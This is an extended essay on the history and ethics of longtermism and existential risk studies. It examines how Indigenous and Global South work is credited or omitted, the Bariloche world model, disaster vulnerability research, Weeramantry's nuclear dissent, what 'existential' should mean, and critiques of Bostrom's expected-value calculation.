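All three traditions contain a duty to future people, which fits MacAskill's remark that the idea is common sense. A vast timescale isn't new either. But none of them seems to include a calculation that compares the number of future people with the number alive now as a basis for deciding what to do.

Comparing numbers of lives is an old practice. In a Mahayana scripture, a ship's captain learns that a robber on board plans to murder 500 merchants. He kills the robber to save them, and also to save the robber from ages in hell. But the captain knows who is in danger and what will happen to them if he does nothing. Longtermists apply similar reasoning to people who may never exist, and multiply their number by a very small change in probability.

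English-speaking writers developed that method in stages. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that the time at which a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that a nuclear war that caused extinction would prevent some 500 trillion lives, if humanity could otherwise last another ten million years. He put the stakes at a million times those of a war that killed hundreds of millions. Twenty years later, Bostrom added the small changes in probability, arguing that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years.

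Even the arithmetic is therefore much older than the word "longtermism", which MacAskill and Ord coined around 2017. It may still have been new when Sagan and Bostrom did it, but three traditions are a small sample. An earlier example may exist, just as Śāntideva came close to Sidgwick's view of time more than a thousand years before him. For now, the fairest description is that longtermists combined a very old concern, which their introductions rarely claim as their own, with a modern method for setting priorities.

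### When does citing a tradition become taking from it?

Some critics think that longtermists repackage what Indigenous peoples have long taught and add a sentence about the seventh generation as decoration. Whether this is epistemic appropriation, which involves lost credit or harm to the originators, can be judged partly by whom longtermists name, how much of the teaching they keep and who benefits.

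MacAskill mentions the Haudenosaunee in his book *What We Owe the Future*, though not in his *New York Times* essay from the same year. He quotes the line about the coming generations from the Great Law and credits the seventh-generation wording to Lyons. This is more careful than most uses of the phrase because it distinguishes the recorded law from a later speaker's version of it. He cites both to show that concern for future people is widespread.

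A citation like this gives credit, and a writer who knew of the Great Law and left it out would deserve more criticism than one who cited it. Lyons did not want to keep the idea within the confederacy, so a philosopher at Oxford who passes it on is doing roughly what he asked. In 2008 Lyons said that his people had sent him out to talk to others because of his education, telling him, "You get out there and you tell them."

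However, a quotation about coming generations leaves out most of the message's context. Under the Great Law, the clans hold the land as a birthright, and descent runs through women, who "own the land and the soil", choose the chiefs and can have them removed. The unborn are waiting under that particular land. Lyons adds that the Peacemaker made the leaders responsible for all life, including the trees, the fish and the water. Later in the speech he describes how his people lost their land through the doctrine of discovery, the rule that Christian rulers could claim territory where non-Christians lived. MacAskill doesn't need this context to show that other people have cared about the future, but he would need it to claim that the Haudenosaunee were longtermists.

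Roman Krznaric, a British-based philosopher, gives the idea a larger role. His book *The Good Ancestor* too quotes Lyons by name, and it treats seventh-generation thinking as a model for modern institutions. Shorter versions of his argument leave out this detail. The summary of his talk *How Can We Be Good Ancestors?* (2025), for example, lists "Indigenous traditions of long-term thinking" next to cathedral builders and Victorian engineers, without naming a nation. Krznaric also says that people today have "colonized the future" by dumping their problems there. This metaphor could lead readers to think of colonisation mainly as something we do to our descendants, even though the people who supplied the seventh-generation principle are still dealing with colonisation themselves.

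The detergent company does much worse on all three counts. The employee who suggested the name is anonymous in Hollender's account, the quotation she gave him isn't in the Great Law, and the owners kept the profits. Unilever bought the company in 2016, reportedly for around $700 million. Indigenous Corporate Training's *Seventh Generation Principle* criticizes marketers for now using the idea to sell everything from dish soap to cars. The made-up quotation is also plausibly harmful, because people who debunk it may come to doubt other sources too. Wood looked for the company's wording, didn't find it, and ended up doubting Lyons as well.

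Making money from the principle is not necessarily wrong. *Indigenous concepts by Michelle Schenandoah and Neal Powless* advertises a session with two people from traditional Haudenosaunee leadership families who use the principle to advise businesses and charities. They decide how to explain it and are themselves hired to do the advising.

Nothing here shows that MacAskill or Krznaric deprived the Haudenosaunee of credit, and both probably brought Lyons new readers. The Haudenosaunee have probably gained little else. In 2005 the Onondaga Nation went to court over land in central New York that it says the state took illegally. The claim included Onondaga Lake, where the Peacemaker is said to have brought the five nations together. Industry later made it one of the most polluted lakes in the country. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2010, largely because so much time had passed.

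## Has Southern work on global catastrophe been left out of the field's history?

Longtermist books present the Haudenosaunee mainly through a quotation or two. Other work from outside the wealthy West is much closer in form to the field's own. It includes a computer model of the world's future, a method for analysing disaster risk, and a judge's opinion on weapons that could end civilisation.

Beard and Torres's chapter on the field's history mentions none of these. It has only about 40 pages of text, so it leaves out a great deal, and Torres has since published a much longer book, *Human Extinction* (2023). The omission of Southern work is weak evidence of bias unless the chapter covers similar Northern work from the same period.

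### A reply to *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a computer model of the world that linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. They concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and in their standard run the population then fell sharply. They recommended ending growth in both population and industry.

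Some Latin American researchers discussed an early version of the model at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro and thought the MIT team had misunderstood the problem. A group led by the geologist Amílcar Herrera then built a rival model at the Fundación Bariloche, a private research institute in Argentina. The result was *Catastrophe or new society?* (Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues, 1976).

They objected mainly that catastrophe had already arrived for much of humanity. Hunger, illiteracy, bad housing and early death were everyday conditions in poor countries, and halting growth might make them permanent. The first chapter of the Spanish text, which Herrera (2004) reprints, opens with a section called "Miseria y sobreconsumo" ("Misery and overconsumption"). On this view, the world's troubles came from how societies distributed and used what they produced, and physical limits were still a long way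 off.

The two teams also asked different questions. The MIT team asked what would happen if current trends continued. The Bariloche team described a society that gave everyone a decent life, and then tested whether the world had enough land, labour and capital to reach it. Their model is "normative", according to the preface of *Latin American World Model* (Bruckmann, 1976), the proceedings of a conference on it.

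They defined a decent life in terms of basic needs, which included about 3,000 calories a day, a house for every family and 12 years of schooling. The model divided the world into rich countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia, and each region's economy into five sectors: food, housing, education, other consumer goods and services, and capital goods such as machinery. For each year, the program searched for the split of workers and capital between sectors that would give the highest life expectancy at birth.

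Maximising life expectancy has quite different effects from maximising income. A country can raise its average income by making a few rich people much richer, but it can't raise its average lifespan much by helping a few rich people live longer, because there is a limit to how long anyone can live. The quickest way to raise life expectancy in a poor country is usually to feed, house and educate the people who have least.

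The model also treated population growth as largely a result of poverty. In it, birth rates fell as people became healthier and better educated, so a region that met basic needs quickly would have fewer people to feed later.

In the main run, governments adopted the new priorities in 1980. Latin America met everyone's basic needs by the early 1990s, and Africa did so around 2008. The rich countries could slow their growth and still live well. In Asia, however, farmers were using all the suitable land by about 2010, the cost of producing more food took money from housing and schools, and birth rates stayed high. Food supplies eventually fell below what people needed to survive.

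A model intended to answer *The Limits to Growth* also produced a collapse, in Asia, where more than half of the world's people live. The group replied that higher crop yields or slower population growth would prevent it. Asian farmers have roughly doubled their cereal yields since the 1970s, and birth rates have fallen steeply, though mostly without the egalitarian society that the group had in mind.

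The other dates are harder to judge because they were never forecasts. Many Africans still lacked adequate food and housing in 2008, but no government had carried out the plan. The group's work was weakest on politics. It assumed that every region would put basic needs first and share resources equally, but the equations did not model how that would happen. The group also handled pollution and mineral depletion mostly in separate chapters, outside the mathematical model. So although the model could show that poverty was avoidable, it could not refute the MIT team's worries about pollution.

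English-speaking specialists knew about the model at the time. The group presented it in October 1974 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna. The English edition came out in 1976, a year before the Spanish one, *Catástrofe o nueva sociedad* (1977). The economist Hans Singer (1977) reviewed it in *World Development*. The International Labour Organization used a version of the model when it urged governments to make basic needs their priority.

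The group broke up after the army seized power in Argentina in March 1976. The Fundación Bariloche lost much of its funding and staff, and Herrera continued his career in Brazil. According to *Resignifying “the old” and reconfiguring “the new”*, an article in an Argentine journal, people now recognise the report only as the "ideological counterpart" of *The Limits to Growth*. Beard and Torres describe *The Limits to Growth* and quote its conclusion, but don't mention the group's reply.

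The gap affects the chapter's account of population, which doesn't mention that the causes of population growth were disputed in 1976. The chapter summarises Karin Kuhlemann's argument, which counts overpopulation among the slow risks and traces such risks to people's "procreative and livelihood-seeking behaviours" and to their dislike of having such freedoms regulated. The Bariloche group argued instead that people have fewer children once they are less poor. The fall in birth rates since the 1970s gives this explanation some support, although contraception and, in China, coercion also played a part.

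### How vulnerability entered the field

Third-wave researchers took much of their focus on vulnerability from *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018), a paper by three legal scholars in Copenhagen. The three first presented it in Cambridge in 2016, and the editors of the volume that reprints it call their approach "now widely adopted".

Liu and colleagues describe existential risk as hazard times vulnerability times exposure (the shock, the weakness and the link between them). They explain in a note that this shows how the three are related and isn't a valid equation. They argue that extinction doesn't require a single hazard big enough to end humanity, since many minor shocks could add up to the same result.

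They then sort vulnerabilities by cause. Some are part of human existence, such as our need for food and air. Others result from failing to act, such as not building a defence against asteroids, or from careless action, such as planting the same few staple crops all over the world. People maintain a fourth kind on purpose. For example, a government that keeps its missiles ready to launch on a warning accepts a higher chance of accidental war because it believes this deters its enemies. The last three kinds correspond to omission, negligence and intention in law.

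The formula is decades older. In 1979 a group of experts convened by the United Nations defined the total risk from a disaster as hazard times vulnerability times the "elements at risk", meaning the people and property exposed to the hazard. The Colombian engineer Omar Darío Cardona explained this definition in a chapter of *Los desastres no son naturales* ("Disasters are not natural"), which a network called LA RED published in 1993.

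Researchers and practitioners from several Latin American countries had founded LA RED in Costa Rica the year before, to study disasters as social problems. They argued that the disasters that follow natural events such as earthquakes usually have social causes. In 1976, for example, an earthquake in Guatemala killed about 23,000 people. Most of them were poor, many were Indigenous, and a large number died when their adobe houses collapsed, while better-built districts of the capital suffered relatively little.

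In the same 1993 book, Gustavo Wilches-Chaux, a Colombian who had worked on rebuilding after the Popayán earthquake of 1983, described about ten kinds of vulnerability, including physical, economic, political, cultural, educational and institutional ones. He thought they reinforced one another, so a town with weak houses often also had weak institutions and residents whom nobody in government listened to. Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities caused by action or inaction into built, institutional and cultural ones, and all three have close counterparts on his list.

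Disaster researchers had used such categories for years, and the three scholars could easily have learned them from English textbooks, so the resemblance does not show that anyone copied. The Latin Americans did not invent the basic idea either. Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner, who were working in Britain, published "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters" in *Nature* in 1976. LA RED also had members from the North. Andrew Maskrey, who edited the 1993 book, and Allan Lavell, another founding member, both came from Britain.

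In the 2024 reprint, the paper's note on the formula describes it as "common to disaster studies" and cites the 2004 edition of *At Risk*, a textbook by Wisner and three colleagues, and a chapter by the American researcher Ronald Perry. None of the reprint's 82 notes mentions any member of LA RED, the United Nations experts of 1979, or the article in *Nature*.

Liu and colleagues credited the discipline through two recent English-language works. This is normal practice, since scholars usually cite a textbook for an idea that their discipline takes for granted. It also isn't epistemic appropriation in Emmalon Davis's sense, because they did not claim to have invented the formula, and nothing suggests that they had read the Latin American work and concealed it. They were less cautious in choosing other references, and did not restrict themselves to leading specialists. For the history of collapsing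 civilisations they relied on popular books by Jared Diamond and Niall Ferguson, and they also cited Malcolm Gladwell and a blog post.

Beard and Torres give disaster researchers vaguer credit than the three scholars did. They describe the scholars' paper at length and say that vulnerability and exposure "have long concerned" disaster studies, but they don't name any disaster researchers. Someone who learned the field's history from their chapter would associate the idea with Copenhagen.

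The work by Liu and colleagues was still new in some respects. They applied the formula to human extinction, asked whether vulnerability could be the "existential" part of a risk, and added the legal categories. In the terms of this debate, their formulation was new, and the idea was also new to much of the existential risk literature.

Some of LA RED's work would have improved the argument. Liu and colleagues observe that people go on living in dangerous places such as New Orleans, Tehran, Kathmandu and Port-au-Prince, and explain that "sometimes we choose exposure over safety because of competing considerations", including culture, history, identity and economic reasons. LA RED's researchers would have asked who "we" are. A family that builds on an unstable hillside above Port-au-Prince often does so because it can't afford land anywhere else. Its situation is very different from that of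 an official who decides to rebuild a flooded city. The legal categories have the same problem, because negligence requires a negligent party, and in many of the paper's examples that party is humanity or "society". The paper does, however, list growing global inequality among the things that increase exposure.

LA RED also had data on the small shocks that the paper's main claim depends on. From 1994 its members built DesInventar, a database of the landslides, floods and fires that kill a few people at a time and never make international news. They found that losses from these events add up and fall mostly on people who are already poor. This is better evidence about how small shocks accumulate than the collapsing sandcastle analogy the paper borrows from Ferguson, though it doesn't show that they could destroy civilisation.

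The network's ideas may have reached the field indirectly, through the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction. The office adopted DesInventar, and Maskrey went on to run its main global report. Sundaram and Mani thank a member of the office's staff for helping with their 2025 review. An idea that passes through a large international body can easily become common knowledge that people use without crediting its author.

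### A dissent at the International Court of Justice

In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever allows a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. In July 1996 the court advised that using or threatening to use them would generally break the laws of war, but that it could not say whether this would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this point, and the president's casting vote decided it.

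Three of the seven who voted against, Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone, Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana and Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka, did so because they wanted a complete ban. In a dissent of more than 120 pages, Weeramantry argued that no circumstances could make the use of nuclear weapons lawful, because they kill without distinguishing soldiers from civilians, they harm neutral countries, and a nuclear war could threaten all life on the planet. He also argued that a state's right to defend itself could not extend to a weapon that might destroy everybody else.

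He also rejected the idea that the laws of war are a modern European invention, citing Hindu, Buddhist, Chinese, Christian, Islamic and African traditions. He pointed out that in the *Ramayana*, Rama forbids his brother to use a weapon that would wipe out the enemy's whole people, including those who cannot fight. In 1139 a church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians. Muslim jurists prohibited poisoned weapons. He reasoned that because so many peoples had independently limited cruelty in war, states could not dismiss these limits as somebody else's values.

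Weeramantry argues that many traditions recognised such rules, not that people always obeyed them, and his examples support this reasonably well. He could still be accused of choosing them selectively. The Book of Deuteronomy orders the Israelites to leave nothing alive in certain cities. In the *Mahabharata*, a defeated warrior aims a divine weapon at his enemies' unborn heirs, although the epic condemns him for it.

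Finally, Weeramantry argued that the rights of future generations had already become part of international law and that the court had a duty to protect them. Plutonium stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years, so a nuclear war today would injure people who had no part in it. The argument works well for people who will be born into a contaminated world, but it is harder to apply to extinction, because if nobody is born, there may be no one whose rights have been violated. His concern for the distant future therefore overlaps with longtermism but is not identical to it.

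Others made these points as well as Weeramantry. The majority also wrote that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation and harm generations to come. In a 1989 book, the American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss had defended the rights of future generations and looked for the roots of those rights in several religious and legal traditions. Weeramantry was unusual in making the case as a judge on the world's highest court.

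Nuclear weapons are a major subject in the field's history. Beard and Torres cover the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, the scientists' conferences that followed, and research on nuclear winter. They even include a group called International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide. But they don't mention the dissent or the court case.

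### Why the work is missing

Each of the three omissions has a Northern counterpart.

| Missing work | Related work that Beard and Torres discuss | Northern work also missing |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American World Model | *The Limits to Growth* | *Models of Doom*, a British reply to the same report |
| LA RED | Disaster studies, through Liu and colleagues | The 1976 *Nature* article and *At Risk* |
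| Weeramantry's dissent | The Russell–Einstein manifesto | Brown Weiss's book on future generations |

None of the 23 chapter titles in the field's main recent anthology, edited by Beard and Hobson, refers to any of the three. The chapters on global governance and on the representation of future generations would be natural places to cite Weeramantry, but titles are weak evidence of what the chapters cite.

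*Models of Doom* is the most useful comparison. A team at the University of Sussex published it in 1973 and criticised the MIT model's assumptions in detail. The history omits this book too, although the team worked in Britain and wrote in English. It also omits a second world model for the Club of Rome, which Mihajlo Mesarović and Eduard Pestel built in Cleveland and Hanover and which divided the world into regions, as the Bariloche group's model did. *The Limits to Growth* sold millions of copies, far more than any of the others, so fame explains these omissions better than geography does, at least for world models.

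Language explains very little of the omission. The Bariloche report came out in English first, and Weeramantry wrote in English. Only LA RED published mainly in Spanish, but several of its members also wrote in English, and the network put its books online for free. Language may matter more for European work. Beard and Torres list a German children's novel about nuclear war but don't mention Hans Jonas or Günther Anders, German philosophers who both wrote extensively about the possible end of humanity. Jonas's main book has been available in English since 1984.

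Age also explains little of the omission, because the history goes back to Byron. Political defeat may explain more. The coup scattered the Bariloche group just as its report appeared, leaving few people to promote it, and a dissenting opinion is by definition on the losing side. But most of the early warnings that the chapter includes also failed to change policy. Carl Sagan is an exception, and the chapter repeats Mikhail Gorbachev's remark that Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation.

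Discipline seems to be the main reason these authors were left out. The chapter traces the field back to novelists and worried natural scientists, while the missing Southern authors were development researchers, disaster specialists and lawyers. Most of their Northern counterparts are missing too. An international lawyer writing the history would probably have included the 1996 case.

The chapter's early history also consists mostly of people who announced a danger that others had overlooked. The Bariloche group and the Sussex team argued that somebody else had described the danger wrongly, and historians tend to remember a famous warning better than the objections to it. This can happen without prejudice, but it may still affect Southern authors more, because people who live with hunger or unsafe housing have more reason to object when a researcher in Massachusetts places the catastrophe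 in the future.

The three cases are too few to measure that effect, and each was chosen because someone suspected an omission. A fairer test would start with a list of everything specialists in the 1970s and 1980s considered important on world models, disasters and nuclear law, then compare how often today's histories mention the Northern and Southern items. Citation indexes from the period would be enough to compile this list.

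Beard and Torres would probably welcome additions. They write that the field is still overwhelmingly white, male and English-speaking, and hope that a more varied group will bring ideas they can't imagine. But their examples of what this might bring are all fiction, by writers such as Octavia Butler and Liu Cixin. Southern researchers have also produced models, databases and legal arguments, and at least one has since written about human extinction. Graciela Chichilnisky, a co-author of the Bariloche report, became a professor at Columbia University in New York. In 2020, the last year the history covers, she published a paper with Peter Hammond and Nicholas Stern on how much weight to give future people when humanity might go extinct before they are born.

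## Whose existence does "existential risk" refer to?

In the 1970s, the Bariloche group complained that researchers at MIT had treated a catastrophe that much of humanity was already living through as a future event. Some critics of existential risk studies now make the same complaint about how the field treats the end of the world. Whether they are right depends partly on what a risk must threaten to end before it counts as existential.

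The broadest answer comes from Adrian Currie, a philosopher then working in Cambridge. His paper *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* defines an existential risk as "a threat to some thing's existence". By this definition, he takes a personal existential risk when he crosses the road, and our species takes one when it amasses nuclear weapons. People measure a catastrophic risk by its size, such as the number of deaths or the cost of the damage, but on Currie's account they can call a risk existential only after saying what might cease to exist.

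Bostrom's scheme classifies genocide as terminal but only local. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods point out that Bostrom's own example was the annihilation of "several Indian nations". Those nations suffered an existential catastrophe on Currie's definition but not on Bostrom's, because the species survived.

Currie probably didn't mean to start this argument. His paper is about making science more creative, and after giving the definition he returns to threats to the species and to civilisation. In a footnote he calls his definition "idiosyncratic" and says he sees no need for a single orthodox one, as long as people are clear about which they are using.

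The choice of whose existence counts also affects how neglected the subject looks. Bostrom complained that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020 and found 100 papers on "human extinction", 2,103 on "dung beetles" and 7,166 on "genocide". If the end of a people counts as existential, the subject already has a large literature.

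### Peoples whose world has already ended

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), two researchers at Canadian universities, ask "whose world, exactly, is expected to end". They examine popular and academic writing on human extinction, global catastrophic risk and ecological collapse. These writers claim to care about everyone's future, but Mitchell and Chaudhury argue that their real motive is "securing white futures". They contrast this writing with work by Black, Indigenous and other writers of colour, who in their view imagine fairer futures.

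In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson suggested protecting humanity with underground refuges. Because he thought a hundred survivors could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, he proposed filling a refuge with people who already lived by foraging or small-scale farming. Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that he was "quite literally" proposing to imprison and enslave people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that he meant to hire such people with their consent and didn't much care about their race. He also asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

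Hanson is right about this passage, which contains nothing about force. Mitchell and Chaudhury have a better case for a milder criticism. Hanson assumes that the survivors should progress from foraging through farming back to industry, and the foragers are in the refuge to make that possible. He doesn't ask whether the foragers would want to do this. But an assumption in one text is weak evidence of what motivates a whole genre.

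The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte makes a more careful argument, about climate change rather than extinction. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, he objects to stories in which a stable world slides into disaster. Many Indigenous people he knows don't accept these stories, because their peoples have already been through most of what others dread, including collapsing ecosystems, economic ruin, forced relocation and the break-up of their cultures.

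In the nineteenth century, for example, the United States forced many Potawatomi to move from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma. They arrived in a different climate and lost many of the plants and animals they had lived with for generations. Whyte says that for many Indigenous peoples, losing access to an important species is comparable to its extinction, even if the species still thrives a few hundred miles away. He thinks his ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia in which their societies had "dramatically curtailed collective agency".

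The phrase sounds a lot like the second half of Bostrom's definition, which covers drastically curtailing humanity's potential. The main difference is that Bostrom requires the loss to be permanent. The Potawatomi still exist and have their own governments, and much of Whyte's essay is about what Indigenous peoples can do now. He quotes the scholar Lawrence Gross, who wrote that Native Americans have seen the end of their worlds but "survived the apocalypse".

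Whyte is also concerned with something other than the number of survivors. He describes an Anishinaabe word, *aanikoobijigan*, that means both ancestor and descendant, and a habit of asking what ancestors and descendants would think of a decision. On his account, colonisation damaged a web of relationships between people, land, other species and generations, which a people could lose without anyone dying.

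Researchers in Brazil made a similar argument several years earlier. In *The Ends of the World*, first published in Portuguese in 2014, Danowski and Viveiros de Castro (2017) say that the world ended five centuries ago for the native peoples of the Americas. Carey argues more generally, in *What is the plural of Apocalypse?*, that the end of a world is always the end of *the* world for the people who lose it.

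Some researchers consider climate futures in which nobody survives, so a passage in Biopolitical Philosophy's *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (2019) goes too far when it claims that no settler has imagined a climate future "more ecologically dire" than what Indigenous peoples have already endured. The claim may be true of most climate novels.

### Does AI already pose existential risks in the Global South?

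In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale apply a similar argument to artificial intelligence. They claim that Southern populations already face dangers from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those other researchers expect from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Drawing on Liu and colleagues, they say that the danger depends on people's vulnerability and exposure as well as the hazard. A shock that Denmark could absorb might ruin a country with no unemployment insurance.

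Their first example is military. The United States and Israel have used partly autonomous weapons in the Middle East and Africa, with documented errors and civilian deaths, and a 2021 United Nations report described weapons in Libya that could seek out targets after launch. Their economic example is call centres in places like the Philippines. They quote a press report that chatbots were used almost 25% of the time, up from under 10% before the pandemic, and might reach 35% by the end of 2021. Finally, they argue that AI increases mining and electronic waste, and that both do most harm in poorer countries with weak environmental agencies.

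These are serious harms, but none of them comes close to ending a people, and AI's part in them is often unclear. Human pilots flew most of the drones in the strikes the essay refers to. Its sources on electronic waste are mainly about phones and other ordinary devices. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, up from about 1.3 million in 2020. AI has become far more capable since, so the job losses may still come, but losing an industry is different in kind from losing a population.

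Singh and Vale argue better when they use Bostrom's own categories. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity reaches the height of its technological powers in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They propose that this description should cover a future in which humanity avoids a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a benevolent one, by means that cause ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations. It probably should, if the misery could never be undone. They can therefore keep Bostrom's definition, but they need evidence that the damage would be permanent, and they give very little.

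The essay criticises the "North-centricity" of the debate, though its authors were doctoral researchers at Edinburgh and Leiden and the AI Now Institute in New York published it. This doesn't weaken the argument, but the essay is not testimony from call-centre workers in Manila or waste sorters in Delhi, who may worry about other things.

### Who acts on humanity's behalf?

Choosing humanity as the thing to protect carries its own political risks. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed that governments put humankind's survival at the centre of security policy. He drew on a theory that leaders turn a problem into a security issue by naming something valuable, warning that it could be destroyed, and asking the public to accept measures that ordinary politics would rule out, such as secret surveillance. The valuable thing is usually the state, but Sears replaced it with humankind.

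In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with opening a discussion that the field had mostly avoided, but they think he moved the theory to a new setting too easily. In their view, speaking of one humanity under threat hides the fact that some people create far more of the danger and others are far more exposed to it. It also ignores a long history in which colonisers classed some people as "savages", closer to nature than to humanity. The Brazilian Indigenous leader Ailton Krenak has likewise asked whether we are really one humanity, given how much violence people have used that idea to excuse.

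Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats, which are usually close and have an identifiable cause, from risks, which can be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but there will always be some risk of extinction. Since there is no world government, the states that are already strongest would probably do the protecting, and Hobson and Corry fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

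Their main example is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world". He imagines a technology that would let almost anyone destroy a city, and considers worldwide surveillance as one way to prevent this. He asks what it would take to survive such a technology and discusses how governments could abuse the surveillance, but a country like Bolivia would not be running it.

Hobson and Corry do not document a case in which their warning came true. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a partial example. It recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons, an arrangement Indian officials have called "nuclear apartheid". The treaty has probably made everyone safer by limiting the number of nuclear states, but it has also helped the five keep their advantage. They still have their arsenals more than half a century after the treaty required them to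 negotiate towards disarmament.

Other critics also worry about emergency politics. *Apocalypse from below*, an article on political theory, counts Mitchell and Chaudhury among green thinkers who expect apocalyptic thinking to produce authoritarian and discriminatory responses. It adds that some theorists have in the last decade defended such thinking.

### The case for a separate word

Defenders of the narrow meaning can accept almost everything Whyte says about the past. They reply that extinction would destroy every people, including those who have already survived the end of one world. The Potawatomi would lose whatever they have rebuilt in Oklahoma. A person who cares only about the survival of her own nation therefore has as much reason to fear extinction as someone who cares about the species.

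Extinction also removes any chance of recovery. After every past catastrophe, somebody was left to remember the dead, teach the language or go to court over the land. Beard and Torres cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between losing 1% and losing 99%. His reason is that survivors might rebuild civilisation. Many researchers also count the value of all the future lives that extinction would prevent, but people who reject that argument can still see why recovery matters.

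Separate terms are also practical because different threats require different responses. Deflecting asteroids takes telescopes and rockets, while protecting a people's land takes lawyers and police who will enforce the law. Genocide already has its own name, a treaty that obliges states to prevent it, and courts that try it. If "existential risk" also covered unemployment in Manila, the term would be less specific to extinction, and we would learn nothing new about unemployment.

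I think this reply succeeds for extinction but is weaker for the other half of Bostrom's definition, lost potential. Everyone agrees on what it means for all humans to be dead, but somebody has to decide which potential counts. If humanity lived for a million years in healthy farming villages and never developed advanced technology, Bostrom would call that an existential catastrophe, while many people would be quite happy with it.

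Parfit's comparison can also look different to a small nation. If its members are all among the first 99% of people to die, the nation is extinct before the step from 99% to 100%, which Parfit thought mattered most. How much that last step matters also depends on one's ethics. Karin Kuhlemann judges disasters by the harm to people who live through them, and Beard and Torres note that on this view the large gap between existential and lesser risks disappears.

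The word "existential" also attracts money, which is partly why this dispute is heated. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work was about existential risk. They called on the field to "diversify the definitions" it uses. If funders treat "existential" as a synonym for "most important", people working on other disasters will keep trying to have their problem classed as existential.

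### Can both meanings be used?

The two meanings can rank the same dangers in opposite order. Ordinary influenza is a routine winter illness for humanity as a whole, but it could wipe out an Amazonian people of a few hundred who have had no outside contact and so have little immunity to it. Roughly half of the Nahua in Peru died after loggers made contact with them in the 1980s, mostly from respiratory infections.

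An engineered pandemic could reverse the order by killing nearly everyone in the connected world but never reaching the isolated group, as long as nobody visited them. A funder who wanted to prevent human extinction would pay for vaccines and laboratory security, while one who wanted to prevent the extinction of this people would pay for patrols to keep loggers out. Neither would be mistaken, but they would misunderstand each other if both said only that they were reducing "existential risk".

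A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would rank near the top of existential risks under either meaning of the term. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, which makes such a war one of the likelier ways for civilisation to collapse. It could also destroy small nations that took no part in it, especially those that import most of their food. People who use the term in either sense therefore have good reason to want fewer warheads.

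The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Hobson works, already uses both perspectives. It studies threats to the whole species, but in its statement on global injustice it also describes the European colonisation of the Americas as a past global catastrophe in which over 80% of the Indigenous population may have been lost. The Centre argues that injustice makes global risks worse, for instance when the communities most exposed to a danger have no say in how governments manage it.

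The Centre calls colonisation "catastrophic" rather than "existential", and the field's usual threshold supports that choice. Whyte quotes an estimate that 50 million Indigenous people died. About 500 million people were alive in 1500, so that estimate amounts to roughly a tenth of humanity, the threshold many researchers use for a global catastrophe.

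## Do the field's moral arguments depend on one culture's ethics?

The number of deaths is enough to show that a catastrophe was terrible, but researchers who argue that governments should put human extinction ahead of every other catastrophe usually also count people who have not been born. The best-known version is a short calculation by Bostrom, which critics say depends on the moral views of one small group.

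### The calculation and its premises

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom imagined a future without space travel or computerised minds, in which humanity lasts another billion years on Earth with a billion people alive at any one time. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) would then save an expected 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or 100 million. On this arithmetic alone, that tiny reduction would be better than rescuing 99 million people from certain death.

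Few people would accept that conclusion without some moral premises. Bostrom has to count a life that never begins as a loss, because nearly all of the 10<sup>16</sup> people will never exist if humanity dies out. He also has to give someone born in 900 million years the same weight as a child born today, add lives together without limit, and treat a 1 in 100 million chance of a huge gain as just as good as a guaranteed gain 100 million times smaller.

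The argument also makes a factual assumption, that humanity will last the billion years if it escapes the present danger. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the risk of extinction recurs every century. To have even a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity would have to keep the risk in each one to about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. If the risk stayed at 20% per century and humanity survived this one, it would last about five centuries on average, counting this one. Bostrom's reduction, if made only in this century, would then be worth about 50 lives.

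The answer returns towards 100 million only if the risk soon falls to almost nothing and stays there. Many longtermists expect this, but a forecast about the very distant future is hard to support with evidence. Thorstad made his objection while working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, whose founding director was the longtermist Hilary Greaves, so it was possible to see the problem from within the field's culture.

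### Unrepresentative, undemocratic or mistaken?
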